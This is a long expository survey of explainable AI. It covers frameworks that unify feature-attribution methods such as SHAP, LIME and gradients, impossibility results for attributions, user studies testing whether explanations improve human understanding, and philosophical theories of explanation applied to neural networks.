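The multiplication example varied how a feature was removed and how the effect was summarised. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) made these choices explicit and added a third, which model behaviour to explain. They found that each of 26 existing methods is a combination of these three choices.

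A method can remove a feature by setting it to zero or some default, blurring it if it is part of an image, replacing it with draws from the data, or retraining the model without it. It can measure the effect on a single prediction, on the error of a single prediction, or on the average error over a dataset. To summarise the results, it can remove features one at a time, compute Shapley values, fit an equation as LIME does, or search for a small set of features that suffices to produce a high output. SHAP takes a single prediction and summarises with Shapley values. The permutation test, which dates from 2001, shuffles one feature across the dataset and measures how much worse the predictions become. Its users wanted to understand a whole model, and SHAP's users usually want to understand one output, but both methods remove features and measure the change.

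Because the choices are independent, researchers can recombine them, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way. The framework also shows that in some methods, a feature that users might assume has been removed still affects the result. Blurring a photograph leaves large objects such as mountains visible, and LIME's procedure for tables draws replacement values that depend on the original values.

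*Explaining by Removing* makes a reasonable case that the 26 methods share a purpose. Removing a factor to see what difference it makes is John Stuart Mill's method of difference, and psychologists have studied similar reasoning in everyday thought. But the purpose is rather broad. Which features raised a score is a different question from which features made it accurate, since a feature can raise a score and make it wrong.

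Covert and colleagues argue that the correct way to remove a feature is to average over the values it takes among inputs that match on the remaining features, because no other way is consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. This is the calculation that gave the unused postcode 0.25. They acknowledge that other researchers see benefits in the alternative. They also prefer Shapley values for most purposes, but accept that the choice between these and the closely related Banzhaf value may depend on the use. Their framework is useful for identifying the choices an analyst has to make, and they recommend some of the options, but it includes no test that one of two conflicting explanations must fail.

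A short companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), describes the framework as "perhaps the broadest unifying theory yet". But the framework excludes methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. It also excludes methods that pass credit backwards through a network, and models that are interpretable by design. Nor does it cover the counterfactual in the applicant's letter, because that changes the number of missed payments from two to one and doesn't remove the feature.

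### Explaining by approximation

Gradients found a place in a framework two years later. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treated an explanation as a simple model that imitates the black box around one input, which had been LIME's original idea. Their formula is

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

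An analyst picks a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple models, a method $\mathcal{Z}$ for perturbing the input $x_0$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how much a simple model differs from the black box on the perturbed inputs. The explanation is the model in $\mathcal{G}$ with the smallest average loss.

Eight popular methods fit this formula, all with linear equations as the simple models. LIME and Kernel SHAP switch features on and off and compare outputs. Occlusion does much the same, blanking out one part of the input at a time. The plain gradient comes from adding a vanishingly small amount of random noise and comparing slopes instead of outputs, and SmoothGrad uses a larger amount. Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero by a random factor and also compares slopes. In a check of the mathematics on 100 inputs, explanations from the standard software closely matched those from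 the formula.

This is the most complete of the unifications because it offers a purpose and a standard as well as a formula. The purpose is to imitate the black box faithfully. The standard, which Han and colleagues call model recovery, is that if the black box is itself a simple model, the explanation should reproduce that model. They tested this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features, using 2,938 records from the World Health Organization. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients returned each weight multiplied by the value of its feature.

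The second result is hard to call an error, though. If a bank's model subtracts 0.05 for every missed payment and an applicant has missed two, the gradient gives −0.05 and the other methods give −0.10. The first number is the effect of one missed payment, and the second is the effect of both. The applicant could want either. Model recovery is a good standard for someone who wants the weights, so even this standard depends on first deciding what one wants to know.

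For black boxes that aren't simple, Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood (a collection of disturbed inputs), there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least $d$, the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class could achieve over all inputs. The model $x_1 x_2$ illustrates this if the features can take any value. Near $(1,1)$ the best linear imitation is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. At $(1.1, 1.1)$ it gives 1.2 where the model gives 1.21, but at $(3,3)$ it gives 5 where the model gives 9. Rudin's slogan that explanations must be wrong is true in the sense that a simple imitation of a complicated model has to fail somewhere, but the theorem doesn't imply that it fails where the user needs it. If the black box is itself in the simple class, $d$ is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any error.

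The neighbourhood also affects how people grade explanations. In a common test, researchers disturb the features that an explanation ranks as least important and check that the model's output barely changes. When Han and colleagues set these features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A researcher's choice of test can therefore determine which method scores best, perhaps without the researcher noticing.

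Several well-known methods fall outside this framework too, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, which shades the regions of an image that influenced a network's output. The table lists the methods that each of the three frameworks expressly covers.

| Method | Lundberg and Lee | Covert and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
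| Occlusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | No | No |
| Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Permutation test | No | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No |
| Counterfactual explanations | No | No | No |

The later frameworks don't contain the earlier ones. DeepLIFT belongs to the class defined in 2017 but to neither of the two later ones. The counterfactual explanation, which suited the loan applicant best if she meant to apply again, belongs to none of the three. These frameworks unify feature attribution and closely related methods. Han and colleagues say that they deal with whether an explanation is faithful and leave aside whether anyone can interpret it. They put everything about human preferences into the choice of the class $\mathcal{G}$, and consider it unclear what belongs there.

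### A definition that admits everything

Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) were more ambitious and tried to cover every method. Their paper, *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes by how they connect. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and two arrows that meet end to end combine into one.

The template has five objects: inputs, outputs, correct answers, parameters and explanations. One arrow leads from an input and the parameters to an output and an explanation. Another leads from the correct answer, the output and the current parameters to new parameters, which a loop returns for the next round of training. To describe a particular system, a researcher fills in the template, for instance with images as inputs and a network's weights as parameters. If the system explains nothing, she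 uses a single blank symbol for the explanations.

The template usefully makes exact some distinctions that other surveys often draw informally. A post-hoc explainer is an arrow that starts from the inputs, outputs and parameters of a trained model. A model-agnostic explainer starts from the inputs and outputs only.

Barbiero and colleagues define "explanation" by adding a formal language with a fixed vocabulary. An explanation is either a set of sentences in that language or an interpretation that gives such sentences meaning. Their example of a sentence is that if something flies and is not an animal, it is a plane. A heat map from Grad-CAM and a bar chart from LIME both assign relevance to the items on a list, so either format can be converted into the other without loss if the lists are equally long.

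The definition does not require an explanation to be faithful to the model. If a bank attached a small program to its model that printed "the applicant missed payments, so refuse" after every refusal, however the model had reached it, the program would be an arrow with sentences at its end, and those sentences would count as explanations. The paper presents it as a strength that the definition covers answers to "why" questions, feature importance and descriptions of facts, since sentences can state all of these, but sentences can also state things that are false of the model. Likewise, the conversion between heat map and bar chart shows that the two formats can carry the same content, but it does not show which is right when their numbers differ.

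The category-theory proposal gives researchers a common notation but no common formula, purpose or standard. Because it leaves out no methods, it cannot reject any. Barbiero and colleagues mention "understandability" among the notions that still need a mathematical definition. They present their work as the first formal theory of explainable AI, but *A Formal Approach to Explainability* had already set out a formal framework in 2020. That paper starts from the principle that an explanation of an output blends the input with the prediction, and derives theorems from it.

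### When the methods disagree

Practitioners run into the lack of a standard when two methods give different explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement between explanations, turned the answers into measures, and used these to study how often disagreement occurs. Of the interviewees, 84% said they encountered the problem in their daily work. This figure comes from one group, so it can't establish how common the problem is among practitioners generally, but it does show that the problem occurs outside invented examples.

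Some of these disagreements arise because each method correctly answers a different question. Han and colleagues give this as the general explanation, since the methods approximate the model over different neighbourhoods and with different losses. If so, practitioners need to know which question each method answers rather than which method is right, but explanations seldom include that information. According to Han and colleagues, the practitioners interviewed had no principled way to choose between methods and relied on things like personal preference.

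Krishna and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, rethinking the problem from scratch and building new algorithms on a common set of principles. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a more practical route and changes the model. Developers train it both to predict accurately and to behave so that different explainers agree about it, and they can set how much agreement they want. This could leave a bank with fewer conflicting explanations. But two explainers can agree and both miss what the bank needs to know, so agreement is at best indirect evidence that an explanation is correct. The paper takes no position on the value of such explanations and treats them as one of several signals for checking a model.

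### What an attribution cannot reveal

A user may also mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another. The most damaging results about attribution concern this error. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only an attribution can infer how the model would respond if a feature changed. The loan applicant makes this inference when she reads +0.05 next to her years in one job and concludes that another year would help.

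The theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. When a model adds up separate effects of the features, a linear method gives each feature the number it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

The first assumption is that the features vary continuously around the input in question and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user has in mind. The second is that, for any behaviour near the input, the set of models the user considers possible contains models that behave that way there and follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

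An example with one feature shows what goes wrong. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the score is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input. Completeness then fixes the attribution at +0.3. In one model, the score rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.5 and keeps rising beyond the input. In another, it climbs to 0.7 when the feature is 0.6, falls back to 0.5 at the input, and keeps falling. Both models get +0.3, but increasing the feature would raise the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some model in the rich set has both.

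They state the result in terms of a statistical test. Suppose that a user has a rule for reading attributions that is meant to detect models whose score falls as the feature rises. Its *sensitivity* is the chance that it detects such a model, and its *specificity* is the chance that it correctly passes a model whose score rises, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

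A test that catches falling scores 90% of the time will therefore, in the worst case, wrongly flag rising ones at least 90% of the time. Flagging models at random could do equally well. The same bound applies to tests of whether the output depends on the feature at all. A study of eligibility rules for cancer trials had treated Shapley values near zero as proof that a rule made no difference to patients' survival, but the theorem shows that such values don't guarantee this.

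These are worst cases, and attributions might work better on real networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (one about credit approval) and three of images. They computed attributions for 20 inputs per network, then varied features by up to 10% of their range to see how the outputs changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did on the images. The failures the theorem describes can therefore occur in trained networks, although eight small benchmarks don't show how often attributions mislead in every kind of use.

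The proof has several limits. If the model is linear, the attributions do show how it behaves. For a small enough change, the plain gradient can reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a feature, even where SHAP can't. The proof also doesn't cover features with only two or three possible values, such as whether someone has a clean record. And anyone with access to the model can skip the attribution, change the feature and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, without any false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

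The theorem also doesn't show that Shapley values are false. In the one-feature example, +0.3 is exactly the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, but it is a mistake to read that number as advice. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should first state the task precisely and then look for a method that solves it directly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which is that giving each feature a separate number fails even for some much simpler models, namely very simple functions of a single group of correlated features. In the multiplication model, for example, if income and the record each get 0.5, the additive equation predicts an output of 0.5 for an applicant who has only one of them, but the bank would give 0. A single number for the pair, counted only if both are present, avoids this error. *Sum-of-Parts* therefore proposes attributing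 outputs to groups of features. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that local post-hoc explanations generally tell people little about a model unless they can also assume that the model is simple or robust. That fits the counterfactual in the applicant's letter, which helped little with a stranger's form.

### Correct by what standard?

By 2024 some researchers had concluded that the field lacked a standard for judging whether an explanation is correct. Haufe and colleagues called for one in a paper titled *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, which they later shortened to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). Suppose, for example, that a bank's model estimates applicants' regular income from the deposits in their accounts, but some deposits are expenses that an employer has paid back. The model subtracts these from the total,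 so deposits of 3,000 with 500 in repaid expenses give an income of 2,500. Suppose also that repaid expenses have no connection with whether people repay loans. A formal notion of correctness would have to decide whether an explanation should count repaid expenses as important when the model uses them only to correct the income estimate.

An explanation meant to describe the model should give repaid expenses some weight, because the model's estimate would change without them. But if the explanation is meant to tell the bank what goes along with repaying a loan, a negative weight would be wrong and might mislead a loan officer into thinking that people who claim expenses are bad risks. Mathematics applied to the model alone cannot settle which explanation is wanted. A formal notion of correctness would have to specify whether the explanation is about the model or about the world, and there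 would probably have to be more than one such notion.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explainable machine learning with statistics. Statisticians have long had many summaries of a dataset and no theory that makes one of them the true summary. They can still say that someone has miscalculated a median, or has used a mean where a few enormous incomes distort it. Treated in the same way, an attribution is a summary of a complicated function, and the person who reports it should say what it summarises and which question it answers. On this view, attributions have no single purpose, but each can still be judged correct or incorrect for the question it answers. This fits the evidence better than the hope for one universal theory, since the baseline, the neighbourhood and the behaviour under study all turned out to be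 parts of the question.

In 2026, after nine years of attempts to unify the methods, researchers were still proposing new ways to sort them. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes basing the definition on symmetries, meaning changes that leave something the same. *GFGE* (October 2026), another framework, argues that commercial, regulatory and technical motives explain why people want explanations but don't determine how to structure them. Its review of the field also notes that hybrid methods, such as counterfactuals guided by attributions, fit several of the usual categories at once.

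*In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, reverses the priorities of the category-theory proposal. It defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a representative of a target group to understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. The program that always gives missed payments as the reason would fail this definition, because nobody could prove its sentences correct. An accurate attribution that its reader couldn't follow would also fail. The definition contains no formula, and it leaves developers to work out what a proof of correctness would look like for each kind of explanation. Developers also can't know whether a system explains anything until they have measured what people understood.

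## 2020 to 2026: tests of whether explanations help people understand

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they give people tasks that should be easier for someone who understands. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested two of these tasks. One is predicting the model's output, which researchers now call *forward simulation*. The other is finding a change to the input that would alter the output, which *Rules or Weights?* (2026) calls *counterfactual simulation*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same term for a different task, in which people see an input with its output and explanation, and then predict the output for a changed version of the input.

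The right answer in these tasks is whatever the model would do, even when the model is wrong. For this reason, participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had explicit instructions to predict the system's answer and not to give their own. People can also guess a lot from common sense, for instance that a bank will refuse someone with ten missed payments. The useful figure is therefore the gain,

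$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without them}$$

Researchers also ask people to name the factor that decided an output, describe the model's rule, or notice the model's mistakes. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants chose the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers had made the same decisions on five images, and only their explanations differed. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

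### The feeling of understanding

Asking people whether they understand is much easier than testing them, but people often overestimate their understanding. In a well-known experiment described in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how things like bicycles and zips work, but become much less confident when asked to explain them in detail. This is called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) applies the idea to AI and warns that more explanation may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that Chromik and colleagues found the illusion in explainable AI too, with participants consistently lowering their ratings of their own understanding after having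 to apply it.

People can also underestimate how well they understand a model. *Better Together?* (2024) cites research on white-box explanations, which show a model's inner workings. These information-dense explanations improved people's performance on tests but lowered their ratings of their own understanding, perhaps because seeing how complicated the model was also showed them how much of it they had missed.

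A rise in ratings is therefore hard to interpret. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested texts that a language model wrote to accompany seven kinds of chart and image that explain AI outputs. The texts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26. Readers may well have learned something from the texts, but fluent writing could also raise both ratings without teaching readers anything.

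### Cats, horses and saliency maps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested saliency maps on 64 people with technical backgrounds. The participants predicted whether a neural network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they saw the network's results on 12 similar ones. The network had correctly identified an animal in six of these, missed one in three, and in the other three reported one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were asked about. All participants earned 50p per correct answer.

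People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one photograph in 14. The network had labelled ten of the 14 photographs as containing the animal, so a person who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants could not have known this, but their lower scores suggest that they had learned very little about the network even with the maps.

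Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes, mainly because they expected it to be right more often than it was. Across both groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct sightings, 46.9% of its false sightings and 36.7% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about each type of result.

The maps did affect what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Of the features named by people with maps, 84% were ones that a map can mark, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% for people without maps, who more often mentioned things like the background. Focusing on features that a map can mark could be a disadvantage if the network missed a cat because of poor lighting, since a map can't mark the lighting of a whole photograph. When the network missed an animal, the map was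 also nearly useless, because the maps highlight evidence for an animal and the network had found hardly any. All the maps came from one method and one network, so other maps might work better.

### Rules and examples for insulin

Explanations in words might work better than maps. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of explanation in words, using an invented system that advises people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. The 45 participants did not have diabetes but imagined that they did. Each situation listed three factors, such as hours of sleep, planned exercise and temperature.

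One group received rules, for instance that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose if it had been above 30. A second group received two past cases, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had. A third group received no explanations. The rules are more like the loan applicant's letter than the past cases are, because they state what would have changed the advice. After seeing the system's advice in 18 situations, participants predicted its advice in 30 new ones and picked the factor that would decide it.

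People who had seen rules were better at picking the decisive factor than people who had seen no explanations, who were already right nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Seeing past cases made no significant difference. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the advice. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Van der Waa and colleagues also suspect that the advice was too easy to guess without help.

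The rules also made people feel they understood the system better. But their ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the advice (−0.007), and only a weak, statistically insignificant one with how well they identified the decisive factor (0.19). A study that used only the questionnaire, or only the question about the decisive factor, would therefore have concluded that rules work, while one that used only the predictions would have concluded that they don't.

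In a second experiment, the system was wrong a third of the time, and 45 other people had to decide on the dose themselves. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the system's advice more often than they did without one, even when it was wrong, and neither significantly improved their decisions. A bank's loan officer who receives explanations might likewise agree with the model more often without making better lending decisions. Several participants in the first experiment said they wanted to know why a rule held. MYCIN's explanations to physicians did not include this either.

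### Models with nothing hidden

All of these explanations were partial. Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can follow directly, and *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how much that helps. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. For ordinary apartments, the predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

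A visible model with two features is about as simulatable, in Lipton's sense, as a model can be, and people predicted its output best. People who could see all eight weights of a model did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, similarly found with 1,000 participants that the more operations a model required, the less accurately people worked out its output, or how the output would change if the input did.

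Being able to predict the model's output didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by copying it. But those who saw the simple model and its workings followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model as a black box.

The last test was a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the low number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also made worse estimates than those who didn't, and people who had no model did better than either group. A repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high gave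 similar results.

The later experiments suggest that people overlooked the unusual apartments because they were busy reading the model's weights. When participants estimated the prices themselves before seeing the model, those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out which apartments were unusual, seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage.

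Buijsman had left partly open whether people spot more of an algorithm's mistakes when they understand the reasons for its output. In these experiments, showing people the reasons didn't help by itself, and it could even make mistakes harder to spot. However, the participants were members of the public doing a short online task. A loan officer who used the same model every day might learn its weights well enough to notice when they produced an implausible answer.

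### Heat maps of known accuracy

If people fail with an explanation from a real model, it is hard to tell whether the explanation was wrong or they couldn't use it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated these possibilities by inventing both the AI and its explanations. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw a wavy line and predicted whether the AI would put it in class A or class B. The line contained an extra peak, which meant A, or an extra valley, which meant B. Its many other peaks and valleys made the extra one hard to find without help.

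A heat map marked part of the line. In one group it covered exactly the stretch with the extra peak or valley. In the other three groups, Baer and colleagues shifted it to overlap this stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. The map never showed whether to look for a peak or a valley, so people had to learn this from 20 practice lines with feedback. They then made predictions for 20 more lines without feedback and described the pattern they thought the AI used.

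| Overlap of the map with the right stretch | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More accurate maps helped, but not at every step. Raising accuracy from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A developer may therefore improve a method's score on a mathematical test of faithfulness without helping the people who use it.

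Even with perfect maps, some participants predicted very well and others did little better than guessing. With the two least accurate kinds of map, nobody got more than 75% right. The rule fits in one sentence, but 37 of the 51 people with perfect maps failed to describe it, including some who had predicted well. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their performance only when the maps were fully correct. That is a problem in practice because users of real systems usually can't check whether an explanation is correct, and they may feel they have understood when they haven't.

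Everyone in the experiment saw a map, so it can't show how much maps help compared with no map, although people with the worst maps did hardly better than chance. It also tested only heat maps, and a single sentence telling people to look for a peak or a valley might have helped more than any of them.

### How often researchers test

Other experiments have had better results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* cites Wang and Yin, who found that counterfactuals and feature importance both improved people's performance on tests of understanding. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reports that most user studies of counterfactuals found them useful, usually compared with no explanation. But only 36 (31%) of the 117 papers it covers on counterfactual explanations included a user study, and only 25 tested a particular method on people. Of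 100 papers that proposed methods, just seven compared methods by testing them on people.

Without tests, developers have to rely on their own sense of what people want, which can be wrong. In a study by a group at the University of Ulm, people gave much better ratings to counterfactual explanations with two or three changes than to those with one, although many developers assume that a good counterfactual changes as few things as possible. The ratings measured preference, not understanding.

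For their 2025 paper *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory worked with a librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large research database. They found 18,254 papers that used words such as "explainable", "understandable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". In 253 of these, the title or abstract also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The researchers read those 253 papers and found that 128 included a test with people, which is 0.7% of the original total. Of the rest, 109 had no such test and 16 were off topic.

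This figure is probably too low. The second search did not include the word "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". The abstracts of Baer and colleagues and of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues contain none of the required pairs of words, although the second mentions 3,800 participants. The search also left out reviews, workshop papers and papers in other languages. The 18,254 papers include some that had no explanation to test on users, such as papers using AI to make scientific discoveries.

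Smaller reviews found much higher rates of evaluation with users. Suh and colleagues cite one by Nauta and colleagues, which found such evaluations in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences, and one by Wells and Bednarz, which found them in eight of 25 papers on reinforcement learning. In response to doubts about their search, Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. They also found that nearly half of the 237 relevant papers had not tested their explanations on anyone, although all had words in the title or abstract that suggested human involvement. This finding depends less on the exact total.

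Not all the tests were informative. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many just asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, which measures whether people feel they understand rather than whether they do.

Some researchers replace the participants with software. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an automated agent learns to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations, and its improvement is used to estimate how much the explanations would help a person. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of themselves help to predict what they will do, but a language model made those predictions too. Such tests can show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that a person would find it. Most of the people with perfect heat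 maps, for example, didn't describe the pattern the maps showed.

The counts support the complaint that researchers have called many methods explanatory without testing whether they explain anything to people. They don't show that the untested methods fail, or that a new name for the field would lead to more tests. Suh and colleagues searched for "understandable" and "explainable" together, so their figures don't show whether researchers who prefer "understandable" test more often. Eleven of their 253 papers cited a 2017 article in which Miller, Howe and Sonenberg criticised the field for its lack of tests with people. Six of the eleven included such a test, about the same rate as in the other papers. Eleven papers are too few to settle the matter, but if researchers who cite a direct complaint about missing tests are no more likely to run one, a new name for the field seems unlikely to persuade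 them.

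## 2020 to 2024: applying philosophical theories of explanation to neural networks

Some philosophers thought AI researchers had overlooked existing definitions of explanation. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published a theory of scientific explanation, and by 2020 philosophers of science had developed several rival theories. If one of these theories fits neural networks, researchers could use its definition instead of inventing their own.

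The theories divide an explanation into two parts. The *explanandum* is the thing to be explained, and the *explanans* is what explains it. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) gives the example of an oar that looks bent to someone in a rowing boat. The oar's bent appearance is the explanandum. The explanans consists of the laws of refraction and the facts that the oar is straight and that only part of it is in the water.

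Philosophers often also require *factivity*, which means that everything stated in an explanation must be true. If the oar is crooked, the explanation fails, however convincing it sounds. Factivity is hard for explainable AI to meet, because a surrogate model is usually only roughly true of the model it imitates. Some philosophers therefore drop this requirement.

### Explainable but hard to understand

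Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable and that people have confused explaining them with understanding them. They begin with the trade-off DARPA had assumed between accuracy and explainability, which leads to a strange conclusion in medicine. If accurate systems have to be complex, complex systems can't be explainable, and nobody can judge a system's trustworthiness without an explanation, then nobody can judge the trustworthiness of the most accurate systems, even though accuracy ought to count in a system's favour.

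Their answer is the *indefeasibility thesis*, that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. They argue for it by asking what makes something an explanation. On Hempel's main theory, an explanation is a valid deduction from premises that include a law. Replacing one law with ten that jointly imply it makes the deduction longer and harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. An explanation of why salt dissolved that adds an irrelevant detail, such as that a magician had put a hex on the salt, is a poor one, but on this view it is still an explanation. It would stop being one if it included the claim that only hexed salt dissolves, because that is false.

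Understanding, unlike explanation, depends on the person. Erasmus and colleagues hold that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but that people can have an explanation and still not understand it. Any trade-off is therefore between accuracy and *understandability*. The problem with a complex network is that nobody can follow the existing explanations.

Erasmus and colleagues' argument assumes that whether something is an explanation has nothing to do with its audience, which is disputed. Bas van Fraassen and other defenders of pragmatic theories think that an explanation answers a question asked by someone with particular interests, which is close to Miller's view of "why" questions. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the audience decides only whether an explanation is a good one. They admit that this will be contentious. No experiment could settle the dispute, because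 both sides can agree about what a person was told and whether she understood it, and still disagree about whether it was an explanation.

### Deducing an output from laws

Hempel's *deductive-nomological* theory ("nomological" means having to do with laws) has this schema:

$$\begin{array}{l} L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_n \\ C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_m \\ \hline E \end{array}$$

The $L$s are general laws, the $C$s are statements of particular facts, and $E$ is the explanandum, which follows from them by deduction.

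Erasmus and colleagues apply the theory to a network that classifies mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms. To explain why it classified one image as dense, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight and connection in the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. The classification follows from these by arithmetic.

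A tiny network shows what such an explanation looks like. Suppose that it reads the brightness of just two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = 2h_1 - h_2$$

This invented network outputs "dense tissue" if $s$ is above 1. For an image with brightnesses 0.9 and 0.8, $h_1$ is 0.7, $h_2$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 1.3, so the output is "dense tissue". Every line of this derivation is true. A derivation for the real classifier would have the same form, but with millions of weights.

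Páez argues in his 2024 chapter *Axe the X in XAI* that this is not a Hempelian explanation. In his view, the claim that opaque networks are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown. Erasmus and colleagues agree, and reject that use of the word because it is irrelevant to what people want from explainable AI. They and Páez disagree about whether anyone can give a true description of how a network produced its output.

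Páez says that nobody can, because there is no way to verify which weights a network is using. He bases this on *identifiability*. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters, and deep networks usually aren't. The tiny network isn't either. Swapping its two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, along with their weights, produces a network that gives the same output for every image, so no collection of images and outputs could show which of the two networks produced them.

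But identifiability concerns what people can infer about the weights from data, and anyone who has the trained network's file can read the weights directly. Gradient-based attribution methods depend on this access. Páez's point does hold for outsiders. The loan applicant can't check any description of the weights if the bank's supplier keeps its model secret, though the supplier could solve this by publishing the file.

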